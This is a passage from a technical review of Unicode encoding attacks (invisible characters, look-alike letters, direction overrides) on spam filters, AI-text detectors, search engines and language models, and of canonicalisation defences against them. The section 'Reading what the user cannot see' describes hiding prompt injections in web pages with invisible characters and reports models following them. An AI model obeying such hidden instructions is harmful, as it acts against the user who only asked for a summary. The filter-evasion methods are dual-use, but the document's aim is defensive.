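| 1.5B, film reviews | Clean | 90 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| | Noisy | 87 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
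| 7B, news topics | Clean | 76 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| | Noisy | 72 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| 7B, film reviews | Clean | 91 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| | Noisy | 91 | 88 | 77 | 74 |

Training on noisy text helped in all four cases at the heaviest noise level, by up to 19 percentage points. At lower levels it helped in two cases and hurt in the other two, where scores on clean text also fell by 3 or 4 points. A developer who expects only occasional errors could end up with a worse model from this training.

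Other work is more encouraging. In tests on Bangla news events, *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) found that training on a mix of clean and noisy text made both small classifiers and generative models more robust. The noise in the tests came from speech recognition, and the training text contained the same kind of noise.

### Random noise and chosen attacks

Ordinary users make mistakes at random, so average accuracy over many random changes is a good measure of how well a model will serve them. An attacker can try many changes and submit only the one that works, so the relevant measure is worst-case accuracy, the share of texts the model gets right under every change the attacker is allowed to make.

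The two can be far apart. Suppose a random change makes a model fail on a given text only 2 per cent of the time, and an attacker makes 350 independent attempts, about as many queries as the 2021 search used for each sentence. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98³⁵⁰ = 0.999

Real attempts are not independent, and some texts may have no weak point. But a search that uses the results of earlier attempts needs fewer of them.

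The large models' results on hidden characters and typing errors, from Zhuo and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues, are all averages over random noise, as is the fall from 0.30 to 0.17. Steger and colleagues measured both averages and worst cases. Their ordinary model was about 64 per cent accurate on random splits and 6.1 per cent accurate on the worst splits the search found. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) made the same comparison with typing errors on a small decision model. A few well-chosen errors reversed decisions that the model had made with high confidence.

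None of these studies searched for the most harmful hidden characters to use against a large model. The closest evidence is Charmer's success against Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model, using visible edits. DeepSeek-Reasoner's 70.6 per cent is good evidence that a model can learn to read through a lot of random noise, but we don't know how many of those problems it would still solve if an attacker searched for the few most harmful characters.

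### Reading what the user cannot see

Resistance to hidden characters can also create a new risk. The characters do no harm if a model copes by ignoring them, but if it can work out what a series of them means, an attacker can use them to hide a prompt injection in a web page. A person who asks an assistant to summarise the page would see only the ordinary text.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they could follow instructions invisible to the reader. They did so much more often when they could run code, but rarely unless the prompt gave them a hint about the hidden text. A model's score on noisy mathematics problems does not show whether it can do this, because a model that skips hidden characters may solve the problems as well as one that can decode them.

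## Which systems are still exposed?

Spam filters, detectors of AI-written text and search engines often rely on small models or plain word matching rather than large language models. Some fail even when text is altered much less than it would be by adding three hidden characters per letter.

### Why small systems break more easily

Exact matching is the simplest weakness. A search index lists the pages that contain each word. If an author writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, the index files the page under a different word, and a search for the ordinary spelling misses it.

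Older spam filters have the same problem. Many count the words in a message and give more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, a method called TF-IDF. A word spelled with a look-alike letter is not on the filter's list, so the filter ignores it. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of fraudulent text messages, tested two filters of this kind, Random Forest and XGBoost. Under heavy character changes, their degradation scores were 0.95 and 0.99, which the paper describes as near-total failure. A neural network that reads the words as a sequence scored 0.49.

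Small neural classifiers such as BERT can work from fragments of words, but developers usually train them for a task on one collection of ordinary messages, which contains few English words with Cyrillic letters. Many of these classifiers still use tokenizers from 2018 or 2019. They also produce a label in a single pass, so they can't write out a clean copy of the text before deciding, as some large models do.

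Large models are less exposed, but they can still fail. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots often recognise a look-alike and restore the original character, but one look-alike of the digit 7 defeated most of them. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), large models gave the right answer in 42 of 45 attempts on five emails with odd characters. However, those characters were left over from old mail systems, and the study included no deliberate look-alikes.

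### Spam filters on real phones

The best recent evidence on small systems comes from Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They tested three phone apps that filter text messages, spam models others had published on Hugging Face, and seven classifiers they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of spam that some of these systems caught before and after the researchers altered the messages.

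| System | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 79.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Published DistilBERT model | 97.7 | 91.3 | 31.9 |
| Published RoBERTa model | 99.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| The team's BERT | 99.0 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| The team's LSTM, an older neural network | 93.9 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
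| The team's fastText, a small word-based model | 96.9 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| The team's SVM, which counts words | 76.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

All three apps caught more than three quarters of the unaltered spam and less than half of the altered spam. The SVM and fastText each scored exactly the same on both kinds of change and on reordered text, probably because these models detect only that a word no longer matches, regardless of how the attacker changed it.

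BERT may resist invisible characters because its tokenizer's standard cleaning step deletes them. *RoBERTa* describes a tokenizer with no extra preprocessing, and the RoBERTa spam model did far worse. But cleaning can't be the whole explanation, because another published BERT model fell from 85.2 to 65.6 per cent. Either the cleaning missed some characters or it did not run in every set-up.

The published RoBERTa model caught 99.7 per cent of unaltered spam in this test but only 68.2 per cent in the study's main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A score of 17.6 per cent is a large drop from either figure.

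An attack that works in the laboratory is no threat if the phone network or messaging app removes the characters before delivery. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending messages from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone, ten for each kind of change, over ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact and displayed normally on both phones. The reordering attack failed because the sending app corrupted the direction control character while composing the message. The test used only one sending app, so others might behave differently.

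The researchers used a new SIM card with no history, so that spam could be detected only by its content. Phone networks also look at who is sending messages and how many, and may block spam that an app would miss. However, RCS messages bypass the traditional SMS route and depend more on content filters like the ones tested. The team told the developers about the results six months before publication and had received no reply.

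Small models can learn to handle look-alikes. After retraining with altered copies of a tenth of the spam, covering every kind of attack, BERT caught 99.5 per cent of messages with look-alikes, up from 41.3. That result may be too high, because the paper says in one place that the extra examples came from the training messages and in another that they came from the test set. A second version of BERT, whose extra examples came from the training messages and were altered only with inserted letters and invisible characters, caught 79.7 per cent, so training on one kind of attack evidently helps with another.

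### A detector of AI-written text

Schools and publishers use detectors to judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced letters in machine-written English with look-alike characters and ran the result through a RoBERTa-based detector.

| Letters replaced | Average replacements per text | Texts still detected |
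|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 87% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 68% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 60% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 59% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 59% |

The levelling off is odd, because a detector that relied on intact words should have kept getting worse. If each letter has a 20 per cent chance of changing, a five-letter word stays intact about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). At 30 per cent, that falls to 17 per cent.

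One possible explanation is that the detector tends to label text as machine-written whatever its content. At its normal threshold, it also flagged 76.3 per cent of abstracts by human scientists. Some of the 59 per cent may therefore be texts that it could no longer read but flagged anyway. At a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any human-written text, it caught 1.2 per cent of machine-written texts.

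Creanga and Dinu suggest that look-alike characters turn common tokens into "rare or unknown ones ([UNK])". With a standard RoBERTa tokenizer, the tokens can become rare but not unknown. This tokenizer never produces [UNK] because, as *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024) notes, Hugging Face built it from GPT-2's tokenizer.

Adding Cyrillic letters to the vocabulary would not remove the problem. In the experiment, replacing the look-alikes with Latin letters before tokenization cut the share of texts that escaped from 41 to 2 per cent.

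Other detectors show a similar pattern. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on both ordinary and altered text. The detector then scored a random machine-written text above a random human one 99.8% of the time with invisible characters and 96.7% of the time with look-alikes. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors against zero-width characters and found that all nine recovered completely once a program stripped those characters out. Two services running the same detector can therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are, depending on whether they clean the text first.

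### Search engines in 2023

Search engines have to match the text of a query to the text of a page. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested whether an encoding attack could prevent that match. The experiments later appeared in Boucher's thesis.

The team copied articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English, and made a version of each article with each kind of change. They indexed all 224,219 articles in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that they ran themselves. For Google and Bing, they put 100 articles on a public website and asked the companies to index it. After a year, Google still had not indexed some of the pages, and Bing had indexed fewer than Google.

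In the hiding test, the researchers searched for an article's ordinary title and counted how often the altered page was missing from the first page of results. In the surfacing test, they searched for the altered title and counted how often the page with the same alteration appeared. The table gives both as percentages.

| Change | Google: hidden | Google: surfaced | Bing: hidden | Bing: surfaced | Elasticsearch: hidden | Elasticsearch: surfaced |
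|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 2 | 98 | 1 | 98 |
| Zero-width space | 100 | 45 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 0 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | 45 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 34 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 99 |
| Look-alikes | 100 | 97 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 99 |
| Right-to-left override | 100 | 98 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Google already ignored joiners and non-joiners. That also explains why an unaltered search found the unaltered page only 39 per cent of the time. Google seems to have treated the unaltered page and the two joiner versions as duplicates and shown just one of them. If it picked at random, each would appear about a third of the time. The actual figures were 39, 45 and 34 per cent.

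The zero for Elasticsearch is harder to explain. The program may have treated each zero-width space as the end of a word. A title with a zero-width space between every two letters would then become a series of single letters, which match almost every page. Boucher suggests instead that the program ignored these spaces in queries, but then the altered and ordinary titles would have given the same results. In a variant with a random number of the spaces in each title, the altered title found the altered page 99 per cent of the time, while the ordinary title still missed it.

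These tests altered whole titles. In a lighter test on the open web, the team put up to nine changes into each of 100 ordinary questions and measured how many of the original results disappeared:

disruption = 1 − (results shared by both searches / results of the original search)

With nine changes, look-alike characters disrupted 77 per cent of Google's results and 88 per cent of Bing's. Overrides disrupted 99 per cent of Google's and 98 per cent of Bing's. Joiners disrupted 2 per cent of Google's and 86 per cent of Bing's.

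Someone who copies a product's name from a social media post and pastes it into a search engine can end up finding only pages that use the same hidden encoding as the post. According to *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post about the research on the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper, regulators who search for the ordinary name are very unlikely to find those pages. Typing the name instead of pasting it avoids this problem.

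The team also gave Grammarly's plagiarism checker 50 altered quotations, and it recognised none of them. They had to leave out deletion attacks because the browser applied the control characters before Grammarly received the text.

Boucher and colleagues notified the two commercial search companies before publishing. Nobody seems to have published a retest since, so the figures don't show how Google or Bing behaves in 2026.

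### When the parts of a system disagree

Many services pass the same text through several programs. A small filter may check a message before a language model answers it, and a person may review the messages it flags. The table shows what the filter, the model and the reviewer would each work from if the service passed on the stored text unchanged.

| Stored text | BERT filter with standard cleaning | Language model that falls back to bytes | Human reviewer |
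|---|---|---|---|
| "technology" with a hidden character inside | The normal word | Two fragments and the hidden character | The normal word |
| "paypal" with a Cyrillic а | Unusual pieces or [UNK] | Unusual pieces | The normal word |
| An override, then 4321 | 4321 | The override and 4321 | 1234 |

In no row do all three have the same text. This matters because the filter's verdict applies to the text that the filter processed. Let f(s) be what the filter receives from a stored text s, and m(s) what the language model receives. The filter can vouch for the model's input only if:

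if f(a) = f(b), then m(a) = m(b)

A filter that deletes hidden characters classifies text the same way with or without them, but the language model behind it may still receive them. The cleaning step that protects BERT from broken words therefore leaves the language model unprotected, unless the service passes it the cleaned text.

A better tokenizer in the language model would not help. Even if the developer gave every hidden character its own token and trained the model to interpret it, the filter would still delete the character and the reviewer's screen would still not show it. The model would be better at reading text that neither the filter nor the reviewer could check.

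*Fact-Saboteurs* measured a disagreement of this kind between a fact-checking system and its readers. With up to five characters in each evidence sentence replaced by look-alikes, the system retrieved only 55.2 per cent of the altered sentences, and its accuracy on true claims fell from 89.0 to 39.6 per cent. Most of the changed verdicts became "not enough info". A reader who opened the source page would still have found the evidence, and it would have looked normal.

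Hidden characters are not always a sign of an attack. *Out of Sight* (2026) proposes that website owners add them to stop AI agents from using their pages. A filter that blocked every page with hidden characters would block these pages too.

Automatic checks for suspicious characters can also disagree with one another and with what a reader sees. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) compared a detector of mixed alphabets, Unicode's list of restricted characters, and the visible difference between letters. The detector can flag a letter from another alphabet even if it looks identical to the expected one, but it doesn't flag a wide or styled version of the right letter, which a reader may notice. A reviewer who sees a warning beside an ordinary-looking word may reasonably dismiss it as a mistake.

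Adding more filters can help or hurt, depending on how the service combines their results. Salman and colleagues combined the seven best published spam models in their test. When a flag from any one model was enough, the combination caught 99.7 per cent of spam with invisible characters and 83.4 per cent of spam with look-alike characters. When all seven had to agree, those figures fell to 5.1 and 7.9 per cent, because one model's error could let a message through.

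The one-vote rule has a cost, since the group repeats every false alarm that any member raises. One of the seven models wrongly flagged 13.0 per cent of legitimate messages, so the group must flag at least that many. If p is the share of messages that are spam, then:

share of flagged messages that are spam = (spam caught × p) / (spam caught × p + false alarms × (1 − p))

If one message in ten is spam and the group catches all of it, at most 46 per cent of the messages it flags will be spam. The maximum is 93 per cent for the BERT model trained on every kind of attack, which wrongly flagged only 0.82 per cent of legitimate messages.

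## What should happen to text before it reaches the tokenizer?

A service can avoid most mismatches in how its programs read text by converting the text to one standard form as soon as it arrives, a step called canonicalisation, and passing that form to every program. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the website of the *Bad Characters* team, compares encoding attacks to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The site advises developers to clean all user input before it enters a language system. It also warns that the right cleaning for an English system may be wrong for a multilingual search engine.

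### What counts as the same text

A canonicalisation function c takes a stored text and returns its standard version. For any texts a, b and s, it should meet three conditions:

if a and b should count as the same text, c(a) = c(b)

c(c(s)) = c(s)

if a and b differ in meaning, c(a) ≠ c(b)

Merging equivalent encodings is what stops an attack.

The middle condition means that cleaning a text twice has the same effect as cleaning it once. Programs often clean the same text twice, and if the second pass changes the result of the first, the program can confuse two different texts. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, a blog post, describes a case from 2013 in which a function for cleaning usernames returned one name on the first pass and "bigbird" on the second. An attacker whose account had the name from the first pass could request a password reset for that account, and the reset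 applied to bigbird's account instead.

The last condition prevents the function from doing too much. Deleting every character would satisfy the other two perfectly.

The conditions can conflict if "the same text" means text that looks the same. The Russian "сор" and the English "cop" look identical but mean different things, so no function can merge all look-alikes and also keep all texts with different meanings distinct. The developer has to decide which texts count as the same for a particular job, and some decisions will depend on the surrounding words.

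A workable order for the steps is:

1. Reject text that contains malformed bytes.
2. Carry out or refuse deletions, then resolve text direction.
3. Remove invisible characters, except where the writing system needs them.
4. Apply Unicode normalisation.
5. Replace look-alikes with letters from the main script of each word, then normalise again.
6. Warn or refuse if the rules give no clear answer.

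### Malformed bytes

Programs differ in how they handle bytes that are not valid UTF-8. According to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a decoder might insert a replacement character, ignore the invalid bytes, or read them in another encoding. Two programs in the same service can therefore get different text from the same bytes.

The Unicode standard requires programs to treat an invalid byte sequence as an error and never as characters. Scherer (2019) quotes the rule in full in *Review of Unicode 2018 Henri Sivonen docs*. Ignoring the invalid bytes is dangerous because it can let a script past a filter. *How Many REPLACEMENT CHARACTERs?* gives the example of a web page with a stray byte in the middle of a "script" tag. The filter doesn't recognize the tag and lets the page through, but the next program drops the stray byte, which leaves a working script.

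Valid invisible characters create the same danger. If a filter searches for a banned word before another program deletes zero-width spaces, a word split by one of those spaces can pass the filter and be rejoined when the space is deleted. The service therefore has to clean the text before filtering it.

### Deletions and direction

Boucher suspects that few applications have a legitimate use for deletion characters, and suggests either applying the deletions or raising a warning. A warning is often safer because the result can depend on the order of operations. Suppose the text contains an x followed by a zero-width space and a backspace. A program that removes the space first will then delete the x, while one that applies the backspace first will delete only the space. To apply the deletions correctly, the developer would have to know which order the reader's software uses.

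Boucher offers three options for handling direction controls. An application can strip them from the text it displays, so that the user sees 4321, the same order the model receives. It can also show a warning, or run the bidirectional algorithm and store the characters in the order they appear on screen. Changing the display helps only if the person at risk is looking at it.

The Unicode Consortium's standard for detecting deceptive text, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS 39, 2026), describes how to do the reordering. A program also needs to swap brackets and comparison signs for their mirror images, because display software mirrors them in right-to-left text. For example, "5 > 3" after a right-to-left override appears as "3 < 5". A program that only reversed the characters would produce "3 > 5", the opposite of what the reader sees.

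Reordering has to come before any replacement of look-alikes. UTS 39 treats the digit 1 as a look-alike of the letter l, and digits and letters follow different direction rules, so replacing one with the other can change the display order. The standard also describes a shortcut that skips the reordering when left-to-right text contains no right-to-left letters. Using this shortcut on ordinary messages would be a mistake. For example, an override followed by 4321 contains no right-to-left letters, so the shortcut would drop the override and leave the digits reversed.

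Ordinary Hebrew and Arabic text needs more care. Putting a whole Hebrew sentence into left-to-right screen order would reverse the letters of every word relative to the model's training text. A developer could resolve or reject direction overrides, which have few legitimate uses, and leave ordinary right-to-left text unchanged. Similarly, UTS 39's rules for the names displayed beside email addresses forbid overrides and embeddings but allow three simple direction marks, including the one that puts an exclamation mark on the correct side of a Hebrew quotation.

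### Which invisible characters to keep

Deleting all zero-width characters does almost no harm to English text, but it can change the meaning of Persian text. UTS 39 gives the example of a sequence of six Persian letters that means "names of". With a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth letter, it means "a letter", as in mail.

Other scripts need these characters too. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and removing it changes the shape of "Sri" in a way readers find unacceptable. Many emoji also depend on the joiner. For example, a woman emoji, a joiner and a laptop emoji display as one picture of a woman at a laptop. Without the joiner, they display as two pictures.

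UTS 39 therefore allows the joiner and non-joiner only in certain places. The non-joiner may appear between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, or in specified consonant clusters in Indian scripts. The joiner may appear only in those clusters. Neither is allowed between the "e" and the "c" of "technology", so a program that follows the rule can delete them there and leave the Persian word intact. An attacker could still put non-joiners in permitted places in Persian, but the letters would then separate on screen and the reader could notice.

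The rule is too loose for Tamil, which needs a joining character in only one case. In most other places where the rule permits one, the character makes no visible difference, so a careful developer would add a stricter rule. The rule is also meant for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, where emoji hardly matter. A chat service that copied it exactly would split the emoji of a woman with a laptop into separate emoji of a woman and a laptop.

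Deleting by category can also miss characters. Unicode classes the zero-width characters and direction controls as format characters, but variation selectors as marks. A program that deleted only format characters would leave in all the noise that Zhuo and colleagues added to the mathematics problems. UTS 39 instead uses the "default ignorable" property, which covers both groups.

Removing invisible characters before normalisation also keeps the function stable. Suppose a text contains an e, a zero-width space and a combining acute accent, in that order. Normalisation cannot join the e and the accent while the space is between them. If the program deletes the space afterwards, its output contains an e and a separate accent. A second pass would join them into é, so c(c(s)) would not equal c(s).

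### What Unicode normalisation does and does not merge

Unicode often has more than one way to store the same character. For example, é can be one code point or an e followed by an accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, and the two that matter most here are NFC and NFKC. NFC merges only sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same. NFKC also merges characters that differ in style or layout.

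| Stored text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e and a combining acute accent | é | é |
| Full-width ａ | ａ | a |
| The single character ﬁ | ﬁ | fi |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| 3¼ | 3¼ | 31/4 |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |
| Zero-width space | Zero-width space | Zero-width space |
| An override and 4321 | An override and 4321 | An override and 4321 |

NFKC does not change the Cyrillic а in "Pаypal" because Unicode defines it as a different letter from the Latin a, even though the two look alike. NFKC alone therefore stops none of the attacks in the last three rows.

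NFKC can also change what text means. It turns 2⁵ into 25 and 3¼ into 31⁄4. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper about a tool for checking automatic transcription, shows that NFKC converts the Fraktur letter 𝔗 into a plain T, although a mathematician may use the two for different things in one proof. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security matters.

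A moderation filter has good reason to use NFKC anyway, since full-width and circled letters severely harmed the performance of nearly every model in *TokSuite*. A mathematics tutor should use NFC and separately handle styled letters inside words. Neither form changes plain ASCII text, so most English text stays the same.

Normalised text can be longer than the original. According to the FAQ, the Arabic character U+FDFA expands to 18 characters under NFKC, growing from 3 bytes to 33 in UTF-8. A service that limits prompt length should measure it after normalisation, or an attacker can get far more text past the limit than the developer intended.

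### Replacing look-alikes one word at a time

Multilingual writers often switch alphabets between words but seldom within one, so Boucher suggests finding each word's main script and replacing letters from other scripts with their look-alikes in that script. "Pаypal" has five Latin letters and one Cyrillic, so the Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a. A Russian word beside it has only Cyrillic letters and stays as it is.

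The program needs normalised text to count the letters in each script correctly. Unicode assigns the styled letters used in mathematics to no particular script. If someone writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic р followed by five of these letters, the program counts one Cyrillic letter and no Latin ones, so it takes Cyrillic as the main script. NFKC normalisation converts the styled letters to ordinary Latin ones, which makes the count five Latin letters to one Cyrillic.

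The program also has to normalise the text again after replacing lookalike letters. If the last letter of "café" is a Cyrillic е followed by a separate acute accent, NFKC cannot combine the two, because Unicode has no single code point for them. Once the program has replaced the Cyrillic е with a Latin e, running NFKC again can combine the letter and accent into é.

This method misses some substitutions. An attacker can write all of "scope" in Cyrillic letters, so that the word has no Latin majority. A two-letter word with one letter from each script has no majority either. Other substitutions use similar letters from the same alphabet, as in the fake name "paypai", which was reported in 2000 and which Boucher recalls. In some fonts a lowercase l, a capital I and the digit 1 look the same, and the word's main script doesn't show which one is correct.

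Boucher warns that deleting words that look suspicious "itself creates an attack vector". Suppose a message reads "Do not approve this loan" and the o in "not" is Cyrillic. A program that deletes that word passes on "Do approve this loan", so the attacker has reversed the instruction by changing one letter. Replacing unfamiliar words with similar ones from a dictionary can also create new attacks. Boucher prefers that the program stop and raise an alarm where the application allows it.

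### What UTS 39 adds

UTS 39 comes with a table of look-alikes much larger than a developer could easily compile. It uses the table to compute a "skeleton" for each string. After putting the characters into display order, the program splits accented letters into letters and accents, deletes the default-ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and splits the accents again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match:

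skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

The skeleton is meant for comparison only. The skeleton of the number 11, for instance, is "ll", which would be useless to a model doing arithmetic. The standard states that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". A service can instead compute the skeletons of names it wants to protect, such as bank names. If a word in a message has the same skeleton as "paypal" but is not "paypal", the service can warn the user.

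*Attacking Only Half the Data* compared cleaning text with all 1,861 entries in the UTS 39 list that map to ASCII and cleaning it with a small table of 47 look-alikes. The full list removed more of the look-alikes but altered 15 per cent of ordinary English documents, compared with 3 per cent for the small table. It also caused four of the nine detectors of AI-written text to wrongly flag more human writing as AI-written, while the small table did this to none. However, the small table restored only 31 per cent of the documents with look-alikes to exactly their original text, mainly because it lacked the Cyrillic look-alike of capital I.

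UTS 39 has other checks that help a program decide when to warn, including one for digits from different number systems. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, so a reader may see 8 where a program that converts digits by value gets 4. A program can't safely replace the digit automatically, because the writer may have meant either number.

Another check looks for more than four accents in a row. It would miss most attacks like the one on CANINE, which could spread five accents across a whole text. The standard also suggests checking whether each character belongs to the normal alphabet of some language, which would probably catch more of these attacks.

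The standard also grades identifiers by how freely they mix scripts. Its middle levels allow Latin with Japanese, or with one other common script, but not with Cyrillic or Greek. But mixing scripts doesn't prove an attack, since the standard's own examples include names like "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE".

### A test string

The following string displays as "The café opens at 12" in software that applies backspaces, although the T is slightly wide. It contains 25 code points, but a reader needs only 20. Square brackets mark characters that would be invisible or hard to recognise in print.

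| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| As stored | Ｔhx[backspace]e caf[Cyrillic е][accent] op[zero-width space]ens at [override]21 |
| Check the bytes | No change, because the UTF-8 is valid |
| Carry out the deletion | Ｔhe caf[Cyrillic е][accent] op[zero-width space]ens at [override]21 |
| Resolve direction | Ｔhe caf[Cyrillic е][accent] op[zero-width space]ens at 12 |
| Remove invisible characters | Ｔhe caf[Cyrillic е][accent] opens at 12 |
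| Apply NFKC | The caf[Cyrillic е][accent] opens at 12 |
| Replace look-alikes | The caf[Latin e][accent] opens at 12 |
| Apply NFKC again | The café opens at 12 |

Any tokenizer now receives the same code points as if someone had typed the sentence normally, so it produces its usual tokens.

### How well does cleaning work?

Cleaning works almost perfectly on hidden characters in English text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, it restored 97 per cent of documents with zero-width characters byte for byte. The rest differed only because NFKC had also changed characters that were in the original. Cleaning also reduced the share of human-written documents with hidden characters that one detector wrongly flagged from 98.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

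Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *DeBERTa-ConPara* whether to clean text before training, before use, or both. They trained detectors on a large collection that included attacked texts, and set each one to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human-written texts. The table gives the percentage of attacked machine-written texts that each detector caught.

| Training text | Text to be checked | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
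|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 11.05 | 1.12 |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 85.78 | 73.80 |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.98 | 96.98 |

The detector in the last row also scored 96.98 per cent on unattacked texts, so cleaning completely removed the effect of both attacks. Training on attacked examples helped a great deal but did not remove the effect completely. The detector trained on cleaned text was trained without any attacked examples, because cleaning had made many of them identical to their originals and the team's program then discarded them as duplicates.

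Mady and colleagues recommend cleaning the text that the detector checks but leaving its training text as it is. The evidence for cleaning the input is strong, but the evidence against also cleaning the training text is weaker. When the input was clean, cleaning the training text made a difference of only about two percentage points overall, whereas three training runs of a single design had differed by more than ten. Leaving the training text uncleaned is still a sensible precaution in case an attacker finds a character that the cleaning misses.

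Their cleaning also strips all accents and deletes every format character. This did no measurable harm on two English collections without such attacks, but it would turn "café" into "cafe", split joined emoji and change the Persian word for a posted letter into "names of".

### Repairing Uzbek with a byte-level model

Fixed rules work least well where two alphabets are in everyday use. Uzbek is changing from Cyrillic to Latin, and official documents often contain both on one page. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, studied scanned technical reports in which OCR software had confused the two. They classified 359 such errors by hand. In 32 of them, the software had switched every letter of a word to the other alphabet, so a rule based on the main script of each word would have missed them.

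Their solution was to train ByT5, the model that reads bytes, to turn damaged lines into correct ones. They made over two million practice pairs by adding look-alikes to clean text in roughly the pattern seen in real scans. As a safeguard against needless rewriting, the system counts how many single-character edits d separate the model's version y from the original line x:

if d(x, y) ≤ 3, use y; otherwise keep x

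The researchers tested the system on 5,204 lines from real scans. New errors are characters that were right before correction and wrong after it.

| Method | Look-alikes repaired | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 7.2% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model | 52.4% | 1,132 |
| ByT5 without training on similar reports | 69.8% | 286 |
| The final ByT5 system | 91.3% | 84 |

The general model often changed document codes that were already correct, such as KMK 2.01.03-19. That is a serious fault in a cleaning step, because every later program would then use the wrong code.

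The 91.3 per cent figure may be somewhat high. Ochilov and colleagues took the proportions of each error type from the same 359 cases they later used to measure the repairs, so the practice text resembled the test cases more closely than it would resemble new documents. All the reports also came from one organisation.

These were accidents, but an attacker who knew about the limit could put four look-alikes in one line. Even if the model repaired all four correctly, the system would reject the repair as too large and keep the attacked line. A service facing attackers should warn someone when a repair is rejected, not quietly pass on the original.

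### One text for the whole service

Cleaning protects a service only if the filter and the language model both receive the cleaned text, c(s). The reviewer should also see c(s), with a mark wherever it differs from what the user sent. Logs should record c(s) so that a search for "paypal" finds every message in which the model received that word.

The service should also keep the original text. An investigator needs it to tell an attack from a typing accident, and a user whose Persian message came out wrong needs it to show what happened. It also lets a developer clean the text again when the rules change. The Unicode Consortium does not guarantee that skeletons stay the same between versions, and a character's normal form can change if an old program processed it before Unicode had defined it. Using different Unicode versions in the filter and the model would bring back the disagreement that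 canonicalisation is supposed to remove.

Prompts need cleaning after the service has assembled them, because joining two normalised texts can produce one that is not normalised. For example, if one part ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, the two should become the single character "â". Retrieved documents and tool results need the same cleaning as the user's message, since an attacker may have written them.

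Software that reviews program code is an exception, because it needs the characters in their stored order, which is the order the computer will follow. It can reject direction controls or display them as visible symbols. The Unicode Consortium publishes separate guidance for programming languages, code editors and compiler warnings.

### What the tokenizer still contributes

Canonicalisation deliberately keeps many unusual characters, so the tokenizer still has to handle them. Byte fallback lets Amharic words, rare names and new emoji reach the model without becoming [UNK]. A well-trained token for the zero-width non-joiner is useful to Persian readers once cleaning has removed misplaced instances of the character. Training on varied token splits may help with genuine misspellings, which canonicalisation should leave alone.

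Mady and colleagues compared tokenizers from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. All three split words containing look-alike characters into fragments instead of producing unknown tokens, so a larger vocabulary would have done little for the detectors they tested. Cleaning the text restored whole words for the model.

A tokenizer's built-in normalizer can do some of this cleaning, but the filter and the log do not receive its output. If a developer leaves the normalizer on, it should not change text that the service has already cleaned. BERT's standard cleaning does change such text in Persian, because it deletes the non-joiners that a careful canonicalisation step has kept.

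### Testing a deployment

Each condition in the definition suggests a test, and a developer can run all of them without a language model.

| Test | Input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | The test string and a plainly typed "The café opens at 12" | The same output |
| Repeating | Any output from the function | No further change |
| Separating | The Persian for "names of" and "a letter" | Different outputs |
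| Preserving | Ordinary messages in every language the service accepts | No change in meaning |
| Refusing | A Bengali four in an account number | A warning |

The Unicode Consortium also provides a file of examples, which any program that claims to normalise text must process correctly.

The ordinary messages used to test the cleaning should come from real users, because rules that work on artificial examples can fail on real text. In the Uzbek study, fixed rules repaired 99.3 per cent of look-alikes in artificial examples but 7.2 per cent in real scans. The sample for each language also has to be fairly large. If the cleaning damages one Persian message in a hundred, a test of 300 messages has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no damage (0.99³⁰⁰).

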